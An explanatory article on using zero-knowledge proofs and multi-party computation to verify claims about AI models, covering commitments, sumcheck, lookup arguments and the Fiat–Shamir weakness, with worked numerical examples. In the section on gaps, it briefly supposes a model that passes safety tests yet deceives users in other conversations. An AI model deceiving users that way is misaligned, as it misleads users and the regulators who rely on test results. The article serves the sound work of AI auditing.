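# Zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation for verifying claims about AI systems

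## Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation

Zero-knowledge proofs and multi-party computation are cryptographic methods for establishing facts about data that stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secrets behind it. Multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Cryptographers developed both in the 1980s, and researchers have applied them to machine learning since about 2017. The methods are attractive for this purpose because the people who build AI systems and the people who depend on them often disagree about facts that only the builders can see.

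Suppose a hospital licenses patient records to an AI developer for a percentage of the revenue. At the end of the year, the developer sends a payment and says the hospital's records accounted for 2 per cent of the model's value. The hospital can't check that figure without the model and every other contributor's data. The developer won't share the model, and the other contributors, also hospitals, may not be free to share their data.

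A customer who pays for answers from a large model could receive text written by a smaller, cheaper one. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, explain that the customer wants assurance that the result came from the declared computation and not from a shortcut or another model, while the provider treats the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) as valuable property.

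A developer may tell a regulator that its system does not deceive users, and attach test scores as support. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026), which presents a design for proving test results about a hidden language model, notes that outsiders often have only the developer's own summary sheet and paid access to the running system. The regulator can't tell from these whether the developer tested the model it now sells, or whether it tuned the model to the test beforehand.

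Handing over the secrets would settle any of these disputes directly, but the side that holds them refuses. Cryptography can verify some claims, though not all, without revealing the secrets.

### Statements, witnesses and commitments

The prover makes a claim and a proof of it, and the verifier checks the proof. The claim is called the statement, and the secret data that make it true are called the witness. Formally, a relation R is a set of pairs (x, w), and a computer can quickly check whether a given pair is in R. A statement x is true if some witness w exists with (x, w) in R. For the customer's dispute, the obvious statement is "a model turns this input into this output", with the weights as the witness.

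That statement is nearly useless, because for almost any output, there are some weights that would produce it. The statement must identify specific weights without revealing them.

A commitment is a short published value that fixes hidden data so that nobody can change them later. Vadhan (2007), in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge*, compares it to a locked box that the sender hands over and opens afterwards. The box has to be hiding, so that the receiver learns nothing about the contents before the opening, and binding, so that the sender can't open it to reveal something else. A common way to build a commitment uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. The sender appends a long random string to the data and publishes the fingerprint of the whole. Without the random string,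 a customer who suspected that a supposedly proprietary model was a free download could hash the free model and compare the fingerprints.

No commitment is both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If the published value carries no information about the contents, it must be consistent with many different contents, so a sender with unlimited computing power could find a second way to open it. At least one of the two properties therefore depends on an assumption that some computation is too hard to carry out.

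With a commitment, the customer's statement becomes "the weights inside this commitment, run on this input, give this output". The regulator's statement in zkLLMPoT has the same form. Its public part consists of the model's architecture, the test questions, the scoring rule, the commitment and the claimed score, and the witness consists of the weights and all the intermediate values of the computation. The auditor, the outside party that chooses what to check, reveals the questions only after the developer has made the commitment, so the developer cannot adjust the weights to the test.

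### What a proof has to do

In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, which first circulated in 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) observed that an ordinary proof reveals more than the truth of the theorem, because anyone who reads it can repeat it to others. They let the verifier toss coins and question the prover, and accepted a tiny probability of error in return. Under their definition, a zero-knowledge proof has three properties.

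- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no strategy of the prover gets it accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the fact that the statement is true.

A proof is zero-knowledge, meaning that the verifier "learns nothing", if the verifier could have produced everything it sees in the exchange without the prover, given only that the statement is true. The procedure that produces such a fake exchange is called the simulator. Nitulescu's *zk-SNARKs* illustrates the idea with a card trick in which the prover shows that a hidden card is red by laying all 26 black cards of the deck on the table. The onlooker is convinced of the colour but learns nothing about which red card it is.

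The square-root protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues is simple enough to run by hand with small numbers. It uses arithmetic modulo a number N, which keeps only the remainder after division by N. Suppose N is 77 and the statement to prove is "23 has a square root modulo 77". The witness is 10, since 10² = 100 = 77 + 23. Anyone could find this root by trial and error because 77 is so small. If N is the product of two secret primes and has many hundreds of digits, there is no known practical method for finding a square root on an ordinary computer. One round goes as follows.

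1. The prover picks a random number r, say 5, and sends its square, u = 25.
2. The verifier tosses a coin and sends the result, 0 or 1.
3. On a 0, the prover sends r itself, and the verifier checks that 5² = 25. On a 1, the prover sends r times the secret, 5 × 10 = 50. The verifier checks that 50² = 2500 and 25 × 23 = 575 leave the same remainder, and both leave 36.

An honest prover passes every time. Suppose instead that the statement is false, because 23 is replaced by a number y that has no square root. Then u and u × y can't both have square roots, because dividing one root by the other would give a root of y. A cheating prover therefore can't answer for at least one result of the coin toss, and has at most a one-half chance of passing each round. The chance of passing twenty rounds is below one in a million.

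A prover who is ready for either coin result holds both 5 and 50, and the same division of 50 by 5 gives the secret. Passing round after round therefore shows that the prover *knows* a root, not just that one exists. The prover also needs a fresh r each time, because answering both coin results with the same r would reveal the secret.

The protocol is zero-knowledge because the simulator can make a valid record without the root, 10, by working backwards. It first picks 1 as the coin's result and 9 as the answer. Since 9² = 81 leaves 4 when divided by 77, it needs a u for which u × 23 also leaves 4, and 37 works (37 × 23 = 851 = 11 × 77 + 4). The record "37, then 1, then 9" passes the verifier's check. Records made this way occur with the same probabilities as real ones, so a real record can't reveal anything about the root. A verifier who picks the bits by some scheme instead of tossing coins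 learns nothing either, because the simulator can guess each bit and restart the round when the guess is wrong. This takes two attempts per round on average.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that if secure encryption exists, every statement whose witness a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof. In principle, this extends zero-knowledge proofs from square roots modulo 77 to claims about neural networks, such as "these committed weights give this output", which a computer can check by running the model once.

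Their method translates the statement into the question of whether the points of a certain network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. The prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of each point separately. The verifier picks a link, the prover opens the commitments at its two ends, and the verifier sees two different random colours. If no valid colouring exists, at least one of the m links would fail this check, so each round catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/m. Goldreich and colleagues repeat the round m² times, which reduces the chance that a cheating prover goes undetected to about e⁻ᵐ.

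For a language model, m would be at least in the billions, and running the square of a billion rounds is infeasible. According to Thaler (2023), *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a naive implementation of the early theory would take the prover trillions of years, even for very short computations. Current systems for neural networks use other methods, chiefly sumcheck, a protocol for checking huge sums, and lookup arguments, which handle functions other than sums and products.

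### Proofs that anyone can check later

Because anyone can use the simulator to fabricate a record of the square-root protocol, a genuine record convinces nobody who wasn't there. The verifier was convinced because u arrived *before* the coin toss, and a bystander can't know that it did. This is a limitation for AI claims, which usually have several audiences. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, describe a hospital that diagnoses a patient with a proprietary model and has to show both the patient and the insurer that the diagnosis came from that model.

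The usual remedy, the Fiat–Shamir transformation, replaces the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function. In the square-root example, the prover draws all its random numbers at the start, hashes N, y and the complete list of squares, and uses the bits of the hash as the tosses. The prover can't choose squares to suit the tosses, because changing any square changes the hash unpredictably. It then publishes the squares and the answers, and anyone can recompute the hash and check the answers at any later time.

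A cheating prover can now make attempts in private, changing the squares until the bits suit. Twenty rounds are enough for many purposes against a live verifier, but a computer can make a million private attempts in a moment. Sixty rounds aren't enough either. Thaler cites a computation of nearly 2⁶⁴ hash values that cost $45,000 in 2020, and reports that the usual recommendation for such proofs is at least 100 or 128 bits of security, meaning that a forger would need about 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps. The hash also has to cover the statement being proved. Several deployed systems had critical vulnerabilities because they left out part of the statement, which let an attacker adjust the claim after seeing the challenges.

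The proofs that matter most for AI models are called zk-SNARKs, short for zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check. *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2011) studied the strongest form, in which the verifier's work hardly depends on the size of the computation. "Non-interactive" means that the proof is a single message. An "argument" is a proof that is sound only against provers with realistic computing power. Convincing proofs of false statements exist, but finding one would take an infeasible amount of computation. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must actually have the witness, the data that shows the statement is true.

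Some zk-SNARKs also need a set-up, in which somebody generates public parameters from random numbers and then destroys the numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge proofs. In practice, as Nitulescu describes, several participants who are unlikely to collude run the set-up together. Other designs need no secret set-up, so anyone relying on a proof needs to know which kind of design produced it.

This helps in the regulator's dispute because everyone can check the same proof. Liang and colleagues call such a certificate transferable because people who receive it later can check it without the computing power the prover needed to make it.

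### Computing on secrets that nobody holds together

A zero-knowledge proof needs a prover who has the whole witness. The hospital's dispute may have no such party, because the answer depends on several hospitals' records and the developer's model, and nobody is supposed to see all of them. Multi-party computation is meant for this situation. As Vadhan recounts, work by Andrew Yao and by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that parties can jointly evaluate any function a computer can evaluate efficiently, without any of them learning more than the output and what follows from it.

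The simplest building block is additive secret sharing, which splits a number into random-looking parts that add up to it. Say hospitals A, B and C want the total number of their patients with a rare disease, but none will disclose its own count. They agree to calculate modulo the prime 101. Hospital A has 20 patients. It draws two random numbers between 0 and 100, say 57 and 88, and picks the third so that the sum is 20 modulo 101: 57 + 88 + 77 = 222 = 2 × 101 + 20. It keeps the first part and sends one of the other two to B and the other to C. B and C do the same with their counts.

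| | Secret count | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 20 | 57 | 88 | 77 |
| Hospital B | 35 | 12 | 64 | 60 |
| Hospital C | 14 | 93 | 5 | 17 |
| Column total modulo 101 | | 61 | 56 | 53 |

Each hospital adds up the parts it holds and announces the total. The three totals add up to 170, which leaves a remainder of 69 when divided by the prime, 101. This matches the sum of the true counts, 20 + 35 + 14. Before the announcement, B knew one part of A's number, 88, which is equally likely whatever A's count is. Even together, B and C had only two of the three parts, which fit every possible count equally well. The prime has to exceed any total that could occur, since a true total of 170 would also have come out as 69. Multiplying two shared numbers is harder than adding them because it requires further messages between the parties, and it uses most of the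 resources in serious computations.

The output can reveal private inputs even when the protocol works perfectly. Once the total of 69 is public, B and C can subtract their combined counts from it and get A's 20. No cryptography prevents this, because B and C use only their own counts and the total that all three agreed to publish.

The example has another weakness, which matters more for settling disputes. If C announces 63 instead of 53, the total becomes 79 and nobody notices. Stronger protocols let the participants catch such cheating, but an outsider who sees only "79" still has to trust that at least some of them were honest. Baum, Damgård and Orlandi (2014), in *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation*, address the common arrangement in which many people hand their data to a few servers that do the computing. Those people take no part in the protocol, so they have reason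 to want a check that holds even if every server is corrupt. The servers provide one by producing a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof of the result while they compute it. Baum and Zok (2026), in *Efficient, UC-secure and Publicly Auditable MPC from OLE & VOLE-in-the-head*, build a version that relies on lighter cryptographic assumptions, and they still note that multi-party computation generally does not guarantee a correct output to third parties. The proof protects only correctness, so servers that pool all their parts can still read the data.

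A zero-knowledge proof convinces outsiders of something about one party's secret, whereas multi-party computation lets several parties compute with their secrets together but doesn't by itself prove anything to outsiders. Peng and colleagues rate the capacity for verification as strong for zero-knowledge proofs and limited for multi-party computation. They also rate it as limited for trusted hardware, meaning chips that isolate a program and sign a report of what they are running. Trusted hardware is much faster but requires trust in the manufacturer.

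### Three gaps

Everything so far concerns whether someone carried out a stated computation correctly on fixed inputs. The disputes described at the start also involved other questions, which better cryptography alone won't settle.

The inputs may be false. Nitulescu's card trick fails if somebody has slipped a 27th black card into the deck. Similarly, hospital A could have entered 40 patients instead of 20, and the computation would have correctly added the wrong numbers. A commitment doesn't prevent this, because it fixes whatever the sender put in, true or not. If the hospital's payment depends on a usage log that the developer keeps, a proof that the payment follows from the log doesn't show the hospital that the log is accurate.

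The computation may measure the wrong thing. The developer can prove that an agreed formula assigns the hospital 2 per cent, but the hospital may think the formula undervalues rare cases, which the proof cannot settle. The problem is more serious for the regulator. In zkLLMPoT, a safety check is the model's score on a chosen set of examples, such as requests it ought to refuse. A model can score well on these and still deceive users in conversations unlike any of the examples, and the proof of its score would still be valid.

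A proof about one committed model doesn't cover undeclared activity, such as a second model running on other machines. The provider could prove the answers that customers challenge and serve the rest from a cheaper model. The developer could train an unannounced model on the hospital's records and never commit to it. Even for the declared model, Liang and colleagues prove only a test score and deliberately leave out the training run to reduce costs, so a developer that trained on records it had no right to use could still obtain a valid certificate for its score. Finding an undeclared model requires some knowledge of which machines exist and what they are doing, which a proof about the declared model doesn't provide.

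## How a neural network's computation becomes a provable statement

A proof system needs the claim "the weights inside this commitment, run on this input, give this output" written as equations between numbers. The usual form, as Peng and colleagues describe it, is an arithmetic circuit. This is a fixed list of additions and multiplications with some public inputs and some hidden ones, and its final results must all be zero. The numbers belong to a finite field, in the simplest case the remainders modulo a prime, as in the hospitals' sum modulo 101. For a language model, the prompt and the reply are public, and the weights and intermediate values are hidden.

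*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives this translation in full for Qwen2.5-32B, a publicly available language model with about 33 billion weights. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a row of 5,120 numbers. The rows pass through 64 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every row takes in information from the rows of earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each row on its own. Both steps consist mostly of matrix products. Between these products, normalisation rescales a row to a standard size, softmax turns attention scores into positive shares that add up to one, and an activation function suppresses some numbers and lets others through. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to pick the next token.

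### Rounding to an integer model

A proof needs a computation with exactly one right answer, but computers normally run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits and rounds after every operation. This means the order of additions can change the result. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Graphics chips split up long sums differently depending on the software routine and on how many requests they process together, so the same weights and prompt can give slightly different scores for the next token. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

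Solberg therefore replaces the network with an integer model, a version rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. Each weight becomes an integer between −127 and 127, and the weights in a column share a power-of-two scale. Before a matrix product, the software converts each row of intermediate values in the same way, using the smallest scale at which the whole row fits. For example, it divides the row (300, −120, 45) by 4 to get (75, −30, 11), because dividing by 2 would leave 150, which is too large. All the products in one sum then have the same scale, so the sum is exact in any order, and the software rounds it only once, at the end.

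One layer of the integer model runs as follows.

1. Round each token's row and normalise it.
2. Multiply it by a weight matrix to get the token's queries, keys and values, and round again.
3. Rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text.
4. Multiply each query by the keys of its own and all earlier tokens. Softmax turns these scores into shares, and the shares determine a weighted average of the values.
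5. Multiply the average by another weight matrix, round, and add the result to the original row.
6. Normalise the new row and multiply it by two matrices. Apply the activation function to one result, multiply it by the other, apply a third matrix, round, and add again.

A model writes its reply one token at a time, but a proof can check the finished reply using a single pass over the prompt and reply. This pass yields the scores at every position, and the prover shows that each reply token was the right choice given the scores at the preceding position. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also certifies the finished sequence, because proving the generation process would need a much larger circuit.

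The provider's customers, however, normally get replies from the floating-point model. FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, also proves an integer version of the model, which always picks the highest-scoring token. A reply generated with floating-point arithmetic or random sampling can differ from the integer version's output (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). In one test, none of 192 floating-point replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position (Ticong, *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*). An honest provider may therefore be unable to prove a genuine reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that these failures leak information, because whether a proof succeeds depends on hidden intermediate values, and someone who sends enough queries can learn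 about those values from which proofs fail.

Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself, even though it is somewhat less accurate. The proof then covers exactly what the customer received, but not the original model, so the provider has to measure the integer model's quality instead of relying on the original's test scores.

Song keeps the floating-point model and proves that the result of each checked operation lies within a published rounding tolerance of a reference value. The errors don't build up, because each check uses the operation's actual inputs. But a tolerance wide enough for honest rounding also allows deliberate shortcuts, such as ignoring earlier tokens that attention barely uses. Under the stricter of two versions of the check, Song puts the upper limit on the computation skipped this way at 19 to 37 per cent for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Both solutions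 have drawbacks, and a buyer would need to know which one the seller had chosen.

### A random check on a matrix product

Sable's field consists of the remainders modulo the prime p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, which is 2,130,706,433. A negative number such as −5 becomes p − 5. A field is useful here because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots in it. Two different polynomials of low degree therefore disagree at almost every point, so checking one random point will probably distinguish them.

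A small matrix product shows how a random check works. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and the claimed product C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random column of numbers r, say (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr, which avoids multiplying A by B. Here Br is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and multiplying this by A gives (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). Cr is (19 + 44, 43 + 100), which is also (63, 143). If a cheating prover changes the 22 in C to 23, the first entry of Cr becomes 19 + 46 = 65, and the check fails.

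If C is wrong, the difference between C and the true product has at least one row that isn't all zeros. The check passes only if that row, multiplied by r, gives zero. For any non-zero number in the row, once the other entries of r are fixed, only one value of the entry it multiplies gives zero. If the verifier draws the entries of r independently and uniformly from the field, the probability of missing an error is therefore at most 1/p. In the example, the change from 22 to 23 goes unnoticed only if the second entry of r is 0. This check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, takes about n² multiplications for n × n matrices, compared with n³ for ordinary matrix multiplication.

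The prover must not know r in advance. A prover who knew that r would be (1, 2) could replace the first row of C, (19, 22), with (21, 21), which also gives 63 when multiplied by r.

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a related check in a proof system for the language model DeepSeek-V3. The check combines all the entries of a matrix using powers of a single random number, so that the entire matrix product can be checked with one equation. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this reduces the circuit from about a billion constraints to about two million. The system also links the network's steps by requiring the combination for each step's output to equal the combination for the next step's input.

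### Sumcheck

The check above still requires the verifier to multiply by A and B, but a customer has neither the weights nor the intermediate values. Sumcheck, an interactive protocol from the early 1990s, reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value at a random point.

The entry 22 in the example is the sum 1 × 6 + 2 × 8, from the first row of A and the second column of B. If k is the position in the row and column, with values 0 and 1, the row (1, 2) is 1 + k and the column (6, 8) is 6 + 2k. Their product is g(k) = (1 + k)(6 + 2k) = 6 + 8k + 2k², and the claim is that g(0) + g(1) = 22.

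The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = 6 + 8k + 2k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 16 = 22 and then picks a random value for k, say 3, at which the polynomial gives 48. To check that result, it needs only one value of each factor, 1 + 3 = 4 for the row and 6 + 6 = 12 for the column, and 4 × 12 = 48. A prover who falsely claims that the sum is 23 has to send a different polynomial, such as 6 + 9k + 2k², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6 + 17 = 23. At k = 3 this polynomial gives 51 instead of 48, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 2/p.

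Longer sums need more variables. A sum of 4,096 terms needs twelve, because twelve binary digits can label 4,096 positions. In general, let g be a polynomial in n variables over a field F, with degree at most d in each variable. The prover claims that the values of g at all 2ⁿ points whose coordinates are 0 or 1 add up to c.

1. The prover leaves the first variable free, sums over all 0/1 values of the others, and sends the resulting polynomial g₁ in one variable.
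2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c. It then sends a random field element r₁.
3. The new claim is that g, with its first variable fixed at r₁, sums to g₁(r₁) over the remaining n − 1 variables. Both sides repeat the first two steps for the next variable.
4. After n rounds, one claim remains: g(r₁, …, rₙ) = v.

A false claim survives each round with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field, and the whole protocol with probability at most nd/|F|. For twelve variables of degree 2 over Sable's field, the bound is about one in 89 million, which is too high when a forger can make attempts in private. Sable therefore draws the random numbers in its sumchecks from an extension field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Each consists of four elements of the small field, as a complex number consists of two real numbers. The model's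 values stay in the small field, where arithmetic is fast.

To check a whole matrix at once, the protocol first extends each matrix to a polynomial in the binary digits of its row and column numbers, with degree at most one in each digit. The verifier asks for the value of C's polynomial at a random point, and the sumcheck reduces checking the prover's answer to checking one value each of A's and B's polynomials. B contains weights, which the prover has committed to. A comes from an earlier step of the network, so the prover must prove the claim about A next. The proof works backwards in this way from the reply, through all 64 layers, to the rows that represent the prompt. This method of working back through a layered circuit comes from the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. Peng and colleagues attribute its popularity for neural networks to the networks'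 layered structure.

### Lookup arguments for everything else

Softmax uses the exponential function, which no low-degree polynomial approximates accurately enough. The integer model replaces it with a public table of correctly rounded results. The prover commits to every input and output of the exponential in the computation and proves that each pair is a row in the table.

Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the hidden values are 2, 0 and 2. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs, which is 1, 0, 2 and 0 times. The verifier then draws a random number Z, and the prover shows that

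1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 0) + 1/(Z − 2) = 1/(Z − 0) + 2/(Z − 2).

If one of the hidden values were 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts on the right could match this except at a few values of Z. For a table of pairs, the verifier draws a second random number β, and each pair (u, v) is replaced with u + βv on both sides. Sumchecks can prove the sums of fractions, so the verifier never sees the individual values.

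The prover can also use a lookup to prove that a number was rounded correctly. To show that 1003 divided by 16 rounds to 63, the prover computes 1003 + 8 − 16 × 63 = 3 and uses a lookup to show that the result is between 0 and 15. For 62, the result would be 19, which is out of range. This replaces a division, which would be awkward to perform inside a circuit, with a multiplication and a range check. Wang treats the square root in normalisation similarly. The prover supplies 7 as the rounded-down square root of 50, and the circuit checks that 7² ≤ 50 < 8².

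Softmax also needs the largest score in each row, because the model subtracts every score from it before applying the exponential. In Sable, the prover states which score is largest, and the exponential's table contains only inputs of zero or more. If another score were larger, the subtraction would give a negative number and the lookup would fail. At the end of the network, the prover uses range lookups to show that no other token scored higher than the chosen one. If the provider uses random sampling, the prover instead shows that the choice follows from the scores and a random seed. The seed depends partly on a number from the customer, so the provider can't simply pick a convenient one.

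### Sums that wrap around

An equation can hold modulo p without holding for the integers, because numbers wrap around to zero when they reach p. In Sable, p is just under 2³¹, which leaves little room for large sums. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, and the sum of the exponentials in softmax can reach 2³⁰ for a text of a million tokens.

Solberg gives an example from normalisation in which the squares of the numbers in a row add up to 130,050. Before looking up the square root in a table, the prover has to multiply or divide this sum by a power of two to bring it into the range from 16,384 to 65,535. An honest prover divides by 4 and gets 32,512, with remainder 2. A dishonest prover could claim that the numbers in the row were tiny and multiply by 2¹⁴ instead. The result is 2,130,739,200, which is p + 32,767, so modulo p it is 32,767. This is in the permitted range,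 and the layer would continue as if the squares had added up to about 2. Sable prevents this with one more lookup, which shows that any sum the prover multiplies was below 2¹⁶ before the multiplication.

Solberg puts such bounds on every operation and proves that, within those bounds, an equation holds modulo p exactly when it holds for the integers. The bounds are easy to miss. During development, a random search found forged values that passed one of the rounding checks before its bound was added.

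Lookup arguments can wrap around too. If a forbidden value a occurs p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the check does not detect the forgery. A proof for 16,384 tokens requires about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times p, so Sable divides them into batches of at most 2³⁰.

The bounds also hold only if the weights are between −127 and 127. With a public model, anyone can confirm this by recomputing the commitment. A provider with secret weights would have to prove this range once for each release, and Solberg hasn't built that proof. Honest users are also affected on rare inputs, when an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. The integer model then has no defined output, and the prover has to stop without producing a proof.

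Some earlier systems, such as zkLLM and zkGPT, avoid wrap-around by using primes of about 255 bits, far larger than any intermediate value. This makes every operation slower, because a number no longer fits into one machine word.

### Running the checks on hidden values

Each chain of sumchecks ends with a claim about a polynomial's value at a random point. When the polynomial represents the weights, the verifier cannot compute that value on its own. ChainSafe's *Understanding GKR* explains that the verifier can either ask for the polynomial and evaluate it, or have the prover evaluate it under a polynomial commitment. A polynomial commitment fixes the polynomial in advance and lets the prover show later that its value at a given point is correct, without sending the polynomial.

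In Sable, the prover splits the weights into columns and treats the numbers in each column as the coefficients of a polynomial. It evaluates the polynomial at twice as many points as there are coefficients, hashes the results in pairs, and then keeps hashing the hashes in pairs until only a few short values remain, which form the commitment. Because of the extra points, the lists of results for two different columns differ in at least half of their positions, so a prover can't hide a small change to a column from a verifier that checks random positions. To prove the polynomial's value at a given point, the prover repeatedly folds the list in half, using a new random number each time, until almost nothing is left. What remains reveals the value, and the verifier checks the folding at 153 random positions.

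This makes the proof much smaller than the model but doesn't hide the weights. Every Sable proof reveals a few hundred new numbers from each column's list, and Solberg calculates that after about 19,000 proofs a customer could use linear algebra to reconstruct every weight. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

Zero-knowledge systems mix random numbers into the committed data and the messages, so that whatever the verifier sees looks random. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to proof systems of this type and increases the prover's work by about 3 per cent.

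### Removing the interaction, and a weakness

The Fiat–Shamir transformation turns the interactive proof into a single message by replacing the live verifier's random numbers with hashes of the proof so far. Sable first hashes the statement, which includes the commitment to the weights, the prompt, the reply and a description of the circuit. Sable then hashes the commitments to all intermediate values and the lookup counts before deriving the random numbers Z and β that test them. The sumcheck rounds follow, and the positions for the final check are derived last. A proof for 4,096 tokens uses about half a million of these random numbers.

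Solberg puts the chance that a single forgery attempt succeeds at about 2⁻¹⁰³. A forger who computes 2⁶⁴ hash values, as in Thaler's example, would have less than a one in 500 billion chance of succeeding.

That bound holds in the random-oracle model, an idealisation in which the hash function returns truly random values. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) recounts that David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved Fiat–Shamir secure in this model in 1996. A real hash function, by contrast, is a short public program. In the early 2000s, cryptographers found protocols that become insecure with any real hash function, though these had been designed to fail.

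In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed the same failure in a standard GKR-based protocol of a kind used in practice. For any hash function, they constructed a circuit for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false result. They also showed that anyone can rewrite any circuit, without changing what it computes, so that a proof of a chosen false output passes. The attack works because a sufficiently complex circuit can contain the hash function and compute in advance the tests that its own proof will face. Security therefore depends on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

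Polyhedra, a company that sold a version of the proof system, quickly released a fix, and Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev soon found another. Both fixes require the circuit to be simpler than the hash function, which isn't possible in every application. Experts disagree about how much the flaw matters. Ran Canetti told Quanta that an attacker might slip a malicious circuit into complicated code without anyone noticing. In the near term, Justin Thaler worries more about ordinary programming errors in implementations of Fiat–Shamir. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* on Schneier on Security, expects no practical break but says the result rules out general security proofs for the method.

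For language models, the danger looks manageable as long as the verifier doesn't take the circuit from the server it is checking. A transformer's circuit follows a well-known design and has no reason to contain a hash function. Solberg requires the circuit's description to come from a public registry, never from the server. This rule also prevents the server from supplying its own lookup tables, which could change the model without changing the weights.

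### Why proving costs more than running

Matrix products take up most of a model's running time, but proving them takes comparatively little work. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. Once the prover has the result, the work for the sumcheck grows with the number of entries in the two matrices, about 34 million.

Most of the prover's work comes from the model's intermediate values. A running model discards these almost immediately, but the prover has to commit to them. For 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 6 × 10¹¹ values, or some 37 million per token. The prover encodes each value at twice the length, hashes it, and includes it in sumchecks that use 124-bit numbers. The model itself uses only 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, for which graphics chips have special circuits. Every rounding step also needs lookups. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025)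 got part of its speed-up by merging the constraints for non-linear steps.

The intermediate values for 16,384 tokens fill several terabytes, so Sable stores only the rows that pass from one layer to the next and computes everything inside each layer three times, once to commit to the values, once to prove the claims about them, and once to open the positions that the final check selects. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens, and at 16,384 tokens attention accounts for about half the work. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead of FlashProve, which also hides the weights, at about 72 to 94 times per graphics chip, measured against ordinary serving software.

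Dividing the work helps with time and memory. *NANOZK*, a 2026 conference paper, proves each layer separately, and Gailly and colleagues spread one proof over several machines. The total work remains large, but the prover does it, and the verifier checks only a few numbers per sumcheck round and a sample of positions.

### What a machine-checked security proof covers

The arguments for soundness are long, and mistakes in them are hard to spot. Solberg acknowledges that no published theorem covers Sable's exact combination of commitment techniques, and instead combines known results round by round. Writing the argument in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a mathematical proof, can reduce the risk of error. According to Help Net Security, the FlashProve team used Lean to prove the completeness, soundness and zero knowledge of its protocol.

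These theorems apply to the protocol as written in Lean. FlashProve also exists as a paper and as running code, and the team doesn't promise that all three match, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with the other two. To narrow the gap, the team wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier agreed with it on every test proof, but no theorem covers the fast verifier. If a lot of money depended on one proof, it would be sensible to run the slow verifier too.

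The prover has no machine-checked guarantee either. This doesn't endanger soundness, because the verifier is meant to reject whatever a faulty or dishonest prover produces. But a programming error in the prover could compromise secrecy by putting information about the weights into the proof. Even a correct prover may leak some information. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal something about the weights, a risk that the current version doesn't address.

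Other teams are working on the gap between theorem and program. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code already in use from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems help complete the proofs that it is correct.

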